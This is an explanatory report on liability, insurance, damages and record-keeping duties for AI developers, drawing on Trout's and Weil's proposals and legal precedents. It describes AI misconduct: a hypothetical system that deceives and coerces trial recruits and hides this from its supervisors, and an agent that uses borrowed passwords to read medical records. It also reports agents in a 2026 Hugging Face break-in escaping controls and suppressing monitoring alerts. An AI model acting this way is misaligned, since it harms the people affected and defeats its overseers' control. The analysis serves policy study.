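The most worrying finding for a scheme that depends on records is that insurers and their customers sometimes find lawyers more useful than engineers for limiting what they owe. They may then keep an investigation's findings secret so that nobody can use them to prove negligence. An insurer that will have to pay a developer's damages shares the developer's interest in keeping an unfavorable report out of court, so insurance could make the problem of hidden test results worse.

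In 2022, Abraham and Schwarcz documented similar failures in other kinds of insurance. According to Trout, they found that some insurers underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to tick boxes instead of reducing harm.

Some cyber insurers, however, have done much better than others. One measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest groups in the American market widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues think that better pricing can't explain all of the difference and that some insurers must have helped their customers avoid losses.

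That may be true, but these figures can't prove it, because an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by turning away companies with weak security. Turning them away doesn't make them safer, so the total harm may be the same.

A German survey offers somewhat better evidence. Losses among businesses with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may already have been more careful. A convincing study would have to compare similar companies before and after they bought insurance.

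Trout and colleagues also argue that sharing data should be easier for AI insurers than for cyber insurers. Figures on how often a chatbot makes things up don't help criminals or reveal anybody's identity, so companies can share them more safely. And because AI changes so quickly, an insurer gains less by keeping old claims data secret. These seem like good reasons for insurers to cooperate, though they don't guarantee that competitors will.

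The hospital accident resembles a surgical error more than a ransomware attack because it involved no criminal. Medicine provides one of the strongest examples of insurance reducing harm. After malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied confidential injury claims together and used what they learned to promote safer methods. Doctors who adopted these methods paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, though other medical advances probably also contributed.

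### When insurance should make people safer

The disagreement is partly about which cases to look at. In his 2025 paper, Trout accepts that insurers sometimes reduce harm and sometimes increase it. He asks whether their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Insurance can reduce harm only if the developer would otherwise take too little care. If the developer already had every reason to take the right amount of care, insurance could only weaken that incentive. Trout expects insurance to help little with small accidents that harm a developer's own customers, because the risk of losing those customers already gives the developer a reason to be careful. He expects it to help more with catastrophes that harm other people.

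He identifies several reasons why frontier developers might take too little care to prevent such catastrophes:

- A developer pays for its own safety research, but competitors can use the results.
- Being first to market may seem more important than being careful.
- A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so that company would bear only part of the cost.
- The founders of young companies may be overconfident, and those who most underestimate the danger may grow fastest.

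An insurer could counter some of this overconfidence by charging the developer a premium now for an unlikely future disaster. Insurers also have to consider rare events themselves. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, so foreseeable risks should bankrupt them no more than once in 200 years.

Trout finds little evidence that the largest developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. They have so much money that insurance wouldn't add much to what they could pay, though it might add a lot for smaller developers. His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), instead treated developers' inability to pay as one of the main reasons to make insurance compulsory. That concern still seems right for a large enough catastrophe.

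Second, the insurer must be able to change what the developer does. Whether it can depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much competition there is. Trout thinks a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, would work best for a few large AI developers. It could pay for research and give safety advice without helping a rival insurer, and developers couldn't avoid a strict inspection by switching to a more lenient insurer.

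Trout also prefers strict liability that falls on one party. The insurer could then concentrate on preventing accidents instead of arguing about blame. The court would ignore the developer's safety case, but the insurer could still use it to set the premium.

Trout's employer would probably benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, although it didn't fund the 2025 paper. His proposal would not suit today's market, in which several firms compete to sell policies that mostly exclude catastrophes.

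### Lessons from nuclear power

The model for Trout's proposal is American nuclear power. Electric companies refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited what a catastrophe could cost them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident and the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. (The government stands behind a third layer.)

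The system has four main features:

- *Compulsory cover:* A plant operator has to carry insurance, so it can't save money by going without.
- *Liability channelled to one party:* Victims claim against a single company, and don't have to sue every supplier that contributed to the plant.
- *A cap:* The law limits the total liability, which lets insurers know the most they could have to pay.
- *A mutual:* Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) belongs to the companies it insures and covers some of their own losses.

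American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on insuring the operators against claims by the public. Its engineers inspect the plants, and it shares their reports and recommendations with the operators. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry formed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice.

These bodies seem to have been influential. In one case, a plant's managers ignored the Institute's warnings, so it took the exceptional step of sending the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Serious incidents have become much rarer since the Institute was formed, and insurers now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

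Nuclear insurers were also surprisingly good at estimating the risk of accidents, even though they had little historical data. They expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the same period estimated one for every 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

This history shows that insurers can judge a rare danger when they employ specialists and have access to the site. But it leaves unclear how much of the improvement came from insurance, because nuclear operators also faced a strong regulator, pressure from other operators and a public that might have turned against the whole industry after another accident.

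Nuclear plants are easier to insure than AI models in some ways. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. Criminals can also use an AI model from anywhere in the world. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a specialised insurer could study each of them closely.

### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance for this liability.

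A liability cap means that the developer doesn't pay the full cost of the worst outcomes. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so victims would be better off if the cap were higher than the developer's assets and the developer had enough insurance to pay up to the cap. He also doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

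Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Even if a law set the cap at $200 billion, it couldn't make insurers sell that much cover. Developers would have to share some of the remaining risk, and public money might have to cover the rest.

In his later paper, Trout warns against requiring every AI company to buy a small policy for routine accidents, because insurers would spend most of their effort on losses that the companies already had good reasons to prevent. He would instead require a few frontier developers to buy much larger policies that cover only catastrophes.

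He would also stop developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the only business it covers. Many large businesses have sensible reasons to own one, such as setting money aside for future losses. But if a developer pays $520,000 to its own captive, the money stays within the same corporate group. The captive's managers work for the developer and may not want to tell it that its safety tests are inadequate.

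A captive still leaves the developer with some reason to be careful. If the developer halves its 2% annual risk of a $20 million loss, the group saves $200,000 a year on average. But it would save the same amount without insurance. The captive adds no outside judgement of the evidence, so if the founder is overconfident about safety, the insurer could be too.

A mutual is an insurer owned by the companies it insures, so each member helps pay for the others' accidents. If five developers formed one and shared losses equally, a $10 billion loss caused by one member would cost the other four $8 billion. Each member would therefore want to see the others' test results before agreeing to share their losses. But members might agree to hold each other to lax standards, so the mutual would need independent inspectors and probably a regulator's supervision.

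A less strict rule could let a captive take part of the risk if an outside insurer took the rest. Suppose the captive paid the first $2 million of the hospital loss and the outside insurer paid the other $18 million. Halving a 2% risk would save the outside insurer $180,000 a year, so it would have good reason to check the developer's evidence. If the captive paid the first $19 million instead, the outside insurer would save only $10,000 a year, which would hardly cover an audit. A law that allowed captives would therefore have to specify how much of the loss an independent insurer must bear.

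## How is payment set when the harm cannot be measured in money?

An independent insurer checks a developer's evidence because it may have to pay a large claim. The hospital group can use its accounts to prove that it lost $20 million. It is much harder to put a dollar figure on the patient's lasting injury, or on what each of 50,000 people lost when the agent read their medical records.

The amount of damages affects how much evidence a developer keeps. In the formula used earlier, the value of safety records rises with *L*, the damages the developer would have to pay. If *L* is smaller than the real harm, the developer has too little reason to keep records. *L* can be too small in three ways.

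| Problem | Example | Effect on *L* |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has no market price | Pain, disability, loss of privacy | The court has to choose a figure, which may be too low |
| The harm is spread across the public | False information during an election | Close to zero, because nobody has the right or a good reason to sue |
| The harm is too large | An AI-assisted attack that kills a million people | *L* stops rising when the developer's money and insurance run out |

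### What an injury is worth

The patient can prove her medical costs with bills and her lost earnings with payslips, but she has no such record for her pain. In England, judges use published guidelines that give a range of awards for each type of injury. American juries have more freedom. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes most damages calculations as "pretty black box." Experts testify, and then the jury comes up with a number.

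Unpredictable awards weaken a developer's incentives less than awards that are consistently too low. Suppose the patient has lost $400,000 in earnings and medical costs, and juries award people like her between $200,000 and $1 million for pain, averaging $600,000. A developer expects to pay $1 million if it loses. Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, with the odds used earlier, good records cut its chance of losing from 90% to 20%, which reduces its expected payment by $700,000. If the law allowed nothing for pain, the reduction would be only $280,000.

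Regulators need a figure before anyone gets hurt, so they use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use a figure of roughly this size. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

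Courts tend to award less than this for a death. Weil tells AXRP that American tort law doesn't count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If the patient had died, good records would have saved the developer $2.1 million on a $3 million award, or $7 million on a $10 million award. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes widening the damages for loss of life.

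The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets each member state decide how to calculate financial losses and whether victims can claim compensation for pain, so the same injury could cost a developer much more in one country than in another. The directive also requires member states to publish final appeal judgments, which the European Commission will collect in a public database. Developers and insurers may eventually be able to see what European courts award for injuries caused by AI.

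In a related field, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that compensation for crime victims must reflect the seriousness of the harm, including mental suffering, and cannot be merely symbolic, according to eucrim's *CJEU Strengthens Protection of Crime Victims by Requiring Compensation for Non-Material Harm*. The ruling concerned state compensation for a man assaulted in Dublin, so it doesn't bind a court in a product liability case.

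### Fixed sums for the exposed records

Most of the 50,000 people whose records the agent read could not show a financial loss. European data protection law lets people claim for non-material damage, but each person has to show that she suffered some. If each of the 50,000 suffered distress valued at $50, the total harm would be $2.5 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $50.

A legislature can solve this by setting a fixed sum per person. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act lets a patient claim $1,000 when someone covered by the Act negligently releases her records, even if she suffered no actual loss. For 50,000 people, that comes to $50 million, more than twice what the hospital group lost. The Act mainly covers organisations that handle medical records, so the patients might have to sue the hospital group, which could then try to recover the money from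 the developer.

Evidence would also affect how many people could claim. A California appeal court held in 2014 that patients must show that an unauthorised person actually viewed their records. Another court would have to decide whether an AI agent counts as a viewer, and the agent's logs might be the only proof of which files it opened.

Fixed sums are crude because a person whose appointment time leaked gets as much as one whose psychiatric notes leaked. The total can also far exceed the harm. At $1,000 per record, a leak of 50 million records would cost $50 billion.

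A legislature could use the sum to reward good evidence. Suppose a developer owed $1,000 per person, but only $200 if it proved that it had tested its safeguards and told the victims promptly. In the hospital case, the developer would save $40 million by proving this. The court would have to judge the tests, but it would not have to decide how much anyone's privacy was worth.

### Restoring what the public lost

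When an oil spill ruins a marsh, it harms everyone who benefits from the marsh, including people who fish miles away. American law lets government agencies act as trustees for the public. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the trustee for coastal and marine resources, and its *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995) describes how the agency calculates what a polluter owes.

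The claim covers the cost of repairing the damaged site, compensation for what the public loses until the site recovers, and the cost of the assessment. Trustees have to spend the compensation on restoring or replacing natural resources. They can let the polluter do the work if it meets their performance standards.

To compensate for the temporary loss, the polluter pays for extra habitat elsewhere. Suppose a spill halves the ecological function of 100 hectares of marsh for four years. The loss is

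100 hectares × 0.5 × 4 years = 200 hectare-years

A restoration project raises the function of another marsh by 20% for 20 years. Each hectare of the project provides

0.2 × 20 years = 4 hectare-years

The polluter therefore has to restore 200 ÷ 4 = 50 hectares.

NOAA also discounts future benefits, usually by about 3% a year, because people would rather have a healthy marsh now than later. Discounting raises the polluter's requirement to about 62 hectares if the project starts at the same time as the damage, and to about 70 if it starts four years later.

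The polluter pays what the project costs, and NOAA points out that the calculation puts no price on the marsh. American trustees rely almost exclusively on this method for damage to ecological services, and the EU uses it too, according to Jones and DiPinto (2018).

Someone still has to choose what to measure, and the choice may change the estimate of the loss. In one of NOAA's hypothetical examples, oil covers 20 acres of marsh, and the trustees use the number of grass shrimp as a sign of the marsh's general health. When the number falls by half, they treat the marsh as having lost half its function.

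The method also gives the polluter a reason to collect evidence about the damage. If the polluter could prove that the 100 hectares recovered after three years, the loss would fall to 150 hectare-years and the project to 37.5 hectares before discounting. But it would gain nothing by proving that it had been careful, so the evidence about the damage would not help anyone judge how safe its ships were.

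### Could restoration work for AI?

No established version of this calculation exists for AI. Tran warns that AI could gradually damage culture and information across borders, and compares slow, diffuse risks with environmental degradation. But counting hectare-years works only under conditions that such harms rarely meet.

NOAA requires a common measure for what the public lost and what it gets in return. The loss and the replacement must also be small enough that each unit keeps roughly the same value. For example, an extra salmon is worth more after a failed harvest than after a good one. The public must also value a unit of the replacement as much as a unit of what it lost.

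A public service might meet these conditions. Suppose the two-day shutdown delayed 2,000 appointments by four weeks each, a total of 8,000 patient-weeks. The developer could pay for extra clinics that let 4,000 other patients be seen two weeks sooner. A regulator could compare the weeks lost with the weeks gained without putting a price on them. But the exchange would be unfair to a patient whose cancer spread during those four weeks.

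The method seems to fail completely for election misinformation. Public trust has no agreed unit, and accurate information next year cannot change the result of this year's vote. It would also be hard to know what people would have believed without the AI system.

A more basic obstacle, according to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, is that no one would be entitled to bring a tort claim over election interference or the spread of misinformation, though Weil doubts that these risks are very large. A legislature could appoint a public trustee for harms like these, but the trustee would still need a way to measure them.

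Some causes are also too indirect for a lawsuit. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Meta's decision increased the risk, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. He suggests regulating the publication of models directly.

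### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

A harm can be measured in money and still be too large for anyone to pay. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. In the worst cases, there would be no functioning court, or nobody left to sue.

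Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages against a developer when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe. A defendant pays these damages on top of compensation for the actual harm.

He imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each injured participant would receive an equal share of that $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages, as well as $100,000 in compensation.

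*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) gives a formula for each claimant's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected cost of harms too large to compensate.
- *C*ₚ is the claimant's ordinary damages.
- *C*ₜ is the total expected cost of harms small enough to compensate.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk.
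- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Fixing an agent that uses stolen passwords is more likely to prevent a disaster than fixing a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, so the agent would lead to a larger award.

### Does the formula charge the right amount?

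Suppose releasing the hospital agent created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 10 chance of the weakness first appearing in a $20 million accident. The expected ordinary damages, *C*ₜ, are then $2 million. If the hospital group is the only claimant and *E*ₚ equals *E*ₐ, its award is

$100 million × ($20 million / $2 million) = $1 billion

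The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million, which equals the risk it created.

Weil later describes *C*ₜ differently, as the compensable harm that the system has actually caused. With that definition, *C*ₜ is $20 million and the award is only $100 million. The developer would expect to pay $10 million, a tenth of the risk. The clinical trial example has the same weakness, because its awards total $2 billion, which is enough only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. The definition in the formula does achieve Weil's aim.

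The award therefore has to grow as warning accidents become rarer. For the same 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe:

| Chance of a warning accident | Warning accidents per catastrophe | Award needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $100 billion |

If the chance is 1 in 100, as in the earlier calculations for the hospital accident, the award already reaches the insurance limit that Weil mentions. If it is 1 in 1,000, the award is again more than most developers could pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are rare, and suggests that the government might then have to approve models before release.

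The formula discourages a developer from preventing small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for example by blocking hospital passwords and no others. If this halves the chance of a warning accident to 1 in 20, the award doubles to $2 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million. But a developer that prevents every small accident pays nothing, however dangerous its system is. When a reader raised a similar worry about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that it was a real problem and said courts should give heavy weight to *E*ₚ.

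### Who estimates the odds?

Weil wants the court to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have at the time of release, given what the developer knew or should have known. This would make pre-release test results very valuable. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If each is 1%, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000.

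If good evidence showed that the second chance was only 0.1%, *N* would fall from $100 million to $10 million and the award from $1 billion to $100 million. With a 1 in 10 chance of a warning accident, the evidence would save the developer $90 million on average, far more than the cost of a thorough audit. Running no tests would not fully protect the developer, because the court would also consider what the developer should have known. But claimants would have to persuade a jury of what the missing tests would have found.

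Experts disagree enormously about these chances, and each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case. Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks before the system has failed. His point about averages is a fair reply about random mistakes, but it doesn't help if juries consistently treat a 1 in a million chance as 1 in 10,000, which would multiply the award by 100.

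The dollar value of the harm is equally uncertain. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so a 1 in a million chance of human extinction would make *N* $80 billion. That figure leaves out everyone who might have lived in the future, and a jury that included them could reach almost any number.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would make developers more careful. He expects courts' estimates to be inconsistent and to miss much of the available information. A developer that cannot tell which risks will lead to an award might decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety research.

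### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts would have to change two rules to make these awards. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a harm that never happened. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules, but not for AI alone, so he considers legislation more likely.

The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. A limit of nine times the compensation would reduce the award from $2 billion to $90 million, less than 5% of the risk that the developer created. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples, but a legislature that adopted his scheme would probably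 have to defend it in court.

Paying $20 million to someone who suffered $100,000 of harm seems excessive and might tempt people to exaggerate how dangerous their accident was. Weil considers directing part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would still pay the full amount, so its incentive would not change.

The scheme remains a proposal. Weil was due to present it in February 2026, alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, includes no damages for near misses. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that an expert panel in early 2025 was pessimistic about legal measures in general, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of rating 11 types of measure.

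### A state indemnity paid for in advance

Trout would charge developers for catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover losses that private insurers cannot, as it does for some terrorism and nuclear losses. Every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

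The fee would depend on the estimated risk. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it might be $100 million. The developer would pay this even if no warning accident happened, so the scheme avoids the main weakness of Weil's. The fee could also stop a developer with few assets from taking a risk whose damages it could never pay.

America's existing nuclear indemnity shows why the fee has to reflect the risk. The government based each plant's fee on its maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to be more careful, except when choosing how large a plant to build.

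A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, the agency would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

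Suppose 30% of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. Anyone who put the chance above 1 in 1,000 would earn a bonus. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect other people to underestimate how common her view is, so she can expect to earn more by stating it.

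Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and ensuring that most of the experts are independent. He would also reward whistleblowers and fine developers that coordinated their answers. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

The fees could pay for safety research that every developer can use. Trout recommends quadratic financing, a matching formula that directs more government money to research that several developers consider useful. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

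Trout's scheme might produce less documentation than Weil's, because developers could express what they know as a probability without revealing the evidence behind it. Trout sees this as an advantage, since some of the evidence would be dangerous to share, but outsiders could not check a safety claim without it. He also recommends basing the fee on computing power. Unless the survey asked about individual developers, a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size. The agency could fix this by giving the independent experts access to each developer's safety case and charging each developer a separate fee.

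Trout notes that a government, like a developer, could not keep a promise to pay for an existential catastrophe. For risks that extreme, the fee would work only as a tax on danger, since nobody could collect the compensation.

### Values that people refuse to price

Some people object to all of these calculations because they think a life, or a fair election, should not have a price. Setting a price can imply that a company may cause the harm as long as it pays. If a repair costs $15 million and the expected damages are $10 million, a developer that considers only its legal costs will not fix the fault.

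If no figure is set for pain or death, the developer pays nothing for that harm and has even less reason to repair the fault. A figure is therefore better than none for deciding how much to pay after an accident. But a society that considers a risk unacceptable can forbid the activity without first calculating what the harm would be worth.

### Court orders and withdrawing a model

A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it, without deciding how much money the loss of privacy is worth. In the hospital case, a court might order the developer to stop its agent from logging in to other systems, delete its copies of the medical records and tell the 50,000 people what the agent read.

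An injunction can also give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence. Suppose the court suspends the agent until the developer proves that the filter rejects borrowed passwords, and each day of suspension costs the developer $500,000 in profit. If the developer has good logs and a working copy of the released version, it might find the fault, repair it and prove that the repair works in four days, and lose $2 million. If it has to reconstruct what happened, it might need 40 days and lose $20 million. Good records would save it $18 million, regardless of how the court valued the harm.

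A developer that can use its records to show which part failed might also persuade the court to disable only that part. Without such proof, the court might have to suspend the whole agent, even for customers who use it safely. Some of those customers might be hospitals, so the judge would have to consider the harm the suspension could cause.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would let a state's attorney general seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the model disrupted critical infrastructure. But liability under the bill begins only after catastrophic harm has occurred, so these powers would probably come too late to prevent a first disaster. A court could still use its ordinary powers after a smaller accident.

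A developer can also withdraw a model voluntarily, but the law may discourage this. Under the European Union's directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any recall, including one by the manufacturer. A developer might therefore keep a model it suspects is unsafe in use to avoid creating evidence against itself. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating a prompt withdrawal as a reason to lower any penalty, while still letting victims claim full compensation.

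Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, other people may have copies that no court order can reach.

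## How are documentation duties enforced?

Proving a repair, winning a refund and rebutting a presumption all depend on records that the developer holds. A developer that expects a record to hurt it can delete it, avoid writing it, or have a lawyer commission it so that nobody else can read it. Courts, insurers, regulators and the developer's own employees can each make these tactics harder or more expensive, but most of their powers begin only after somebody has been hurt or suspects a problem.

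### When records go missing from a lawsuit

In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before that, it can generally delete them on its own schedule, unless another law requires it to keep them. In the hospital example, the duty would begin at the latest when the group complained about the shutdown. If the developer had routinely deleted its test results a month earlier, it would have done nothing wrong.

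Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies if the company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them and nobody can recover or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the group tell the jury about the missing logs. The severe penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or simply give judgment to the other side. (The EU's presumption of a defect, which applies when a developer fails to disclose evidence, doesn't require proof of intent.)

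Even the harshest of these penalties only makes the developer lose the case. Suppose the hospital group has a 95% chance of winning its $20 million with the records and a 10% chance without them. The developer expects to pay $19 million if it keeps the records, $2 million if it deletes them and nobody finds out, and $20 million if somebody does. Deleting them saves money unless the chance of getting caught is above 94%. If the records were less damaging and gave the group a 50% chance of winning, that threshold would be 44%.

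To deter developers from destroying their most damaging documents, the law needs a penalty beyond losing the claim. Under US criminal law, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Courts have enforced record-keeping duties against large technology companies. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, the judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats, which were often deleted after 24 hours. He told the jury it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company.

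A judge can also stop a deletion before it happens. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation by the New York Times and others against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy promises to users. The general duty to keep the logs ended that September. An order to keep everything the hospital agent read would raise the same privacy problem, because the logs might contain 50,000 people's medical records.

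An American judge can protect trade secrets in much the same way as a European judge. A protective order can, for example, require the other side's experts to inspect the code on a computer with no internet connection. The hospital group could then use a failed test in court. But other customers with the same agent might never hear about the failure, especially if the case settled and the papers stayed sealed.

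### The Hugging Face records

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these duties work in practice. OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until well after the danger had passed, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve all its documents, data and communications about the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that these records included notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday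 Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

A letter like this isn't a court order and carries no penalty of its own. But once OpenAI had received it, the company could hardly claim it didn't expect a lawsuit, and deleting the agent's notes would then have risked the severe penalties.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Investigators could hardly have worked this out without the agents' messages. Logs of messages between agents may therefore be as important for a developer as any formal test report.

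Alabama and California sought more information than the published reports contained. Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws in August. At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, which is a binding demand for information. The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

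California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

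The state is using both OpenAI's disclosures and its alleged silence against it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. His office is still waiting for answers to detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that it should publish either more or less.

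### When an insurer cancels the policy

Insurers can punish a false safety claim without waiting for a court to find that the product was dangerous. If a customer misstated something important in its application, the insurer can seek rescission, which cancels the policy from its start. The insurer usually returns the premium and pays no claims.

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication to protect administrators' access to its systems. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, its insurer, Travelers, investigated and alleged that the company had used this protection only for its firewall and not its servers. Travelers sued in July (*Travelers v. International Control Services*), and the two sides agreed in August to rescind the policy. No judge decided whether the answer was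 false or how much it mattered, so the case is a better example of an insurer's bargaining power than of the law.

An AI developer would face the same danger if it told its insurer that its filter rejected borrowed passwords without ever having tested the filter for this. The person who signs the application therefore has a good reason to ask for the test results first and to keep them.

A policy can also require the customer to maintain its safeguards after buying cover. The insurer Columbia Casualty paid a $4.125 million settlement for Cottage Health, a Californian hospital network, after patients' records became accessible online. In 2015, it sued to recover the money, arguing that the network had not maintained the security practices described in its application. The court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the condition applied, because the policy required the two sides to try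 to resolve the dispute out of court first.

Rescission has two drawbacks as a way to enforce record-keeping. Insurers often discover a false answer only when they investigate a claim, so a developer that has no accidents may never be checked. Cancelling the policy can also hurt the victims more than the developer. If the hospital agent's developer had only $2 million and its insurer rescinded a $20 million policy, the hospital group would lose most of its compensation because the developer lied. A legislature could avoid this by copying the British rule for self-driving cars, so that the insurer would pay the victim and then reclaim the money from the developer.

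### Laws that require the documents

Regulators can demand documents even if there has been no accident or insurance claim. The table compares the main laws on advanced models with a bill in Congress.

| Law or bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
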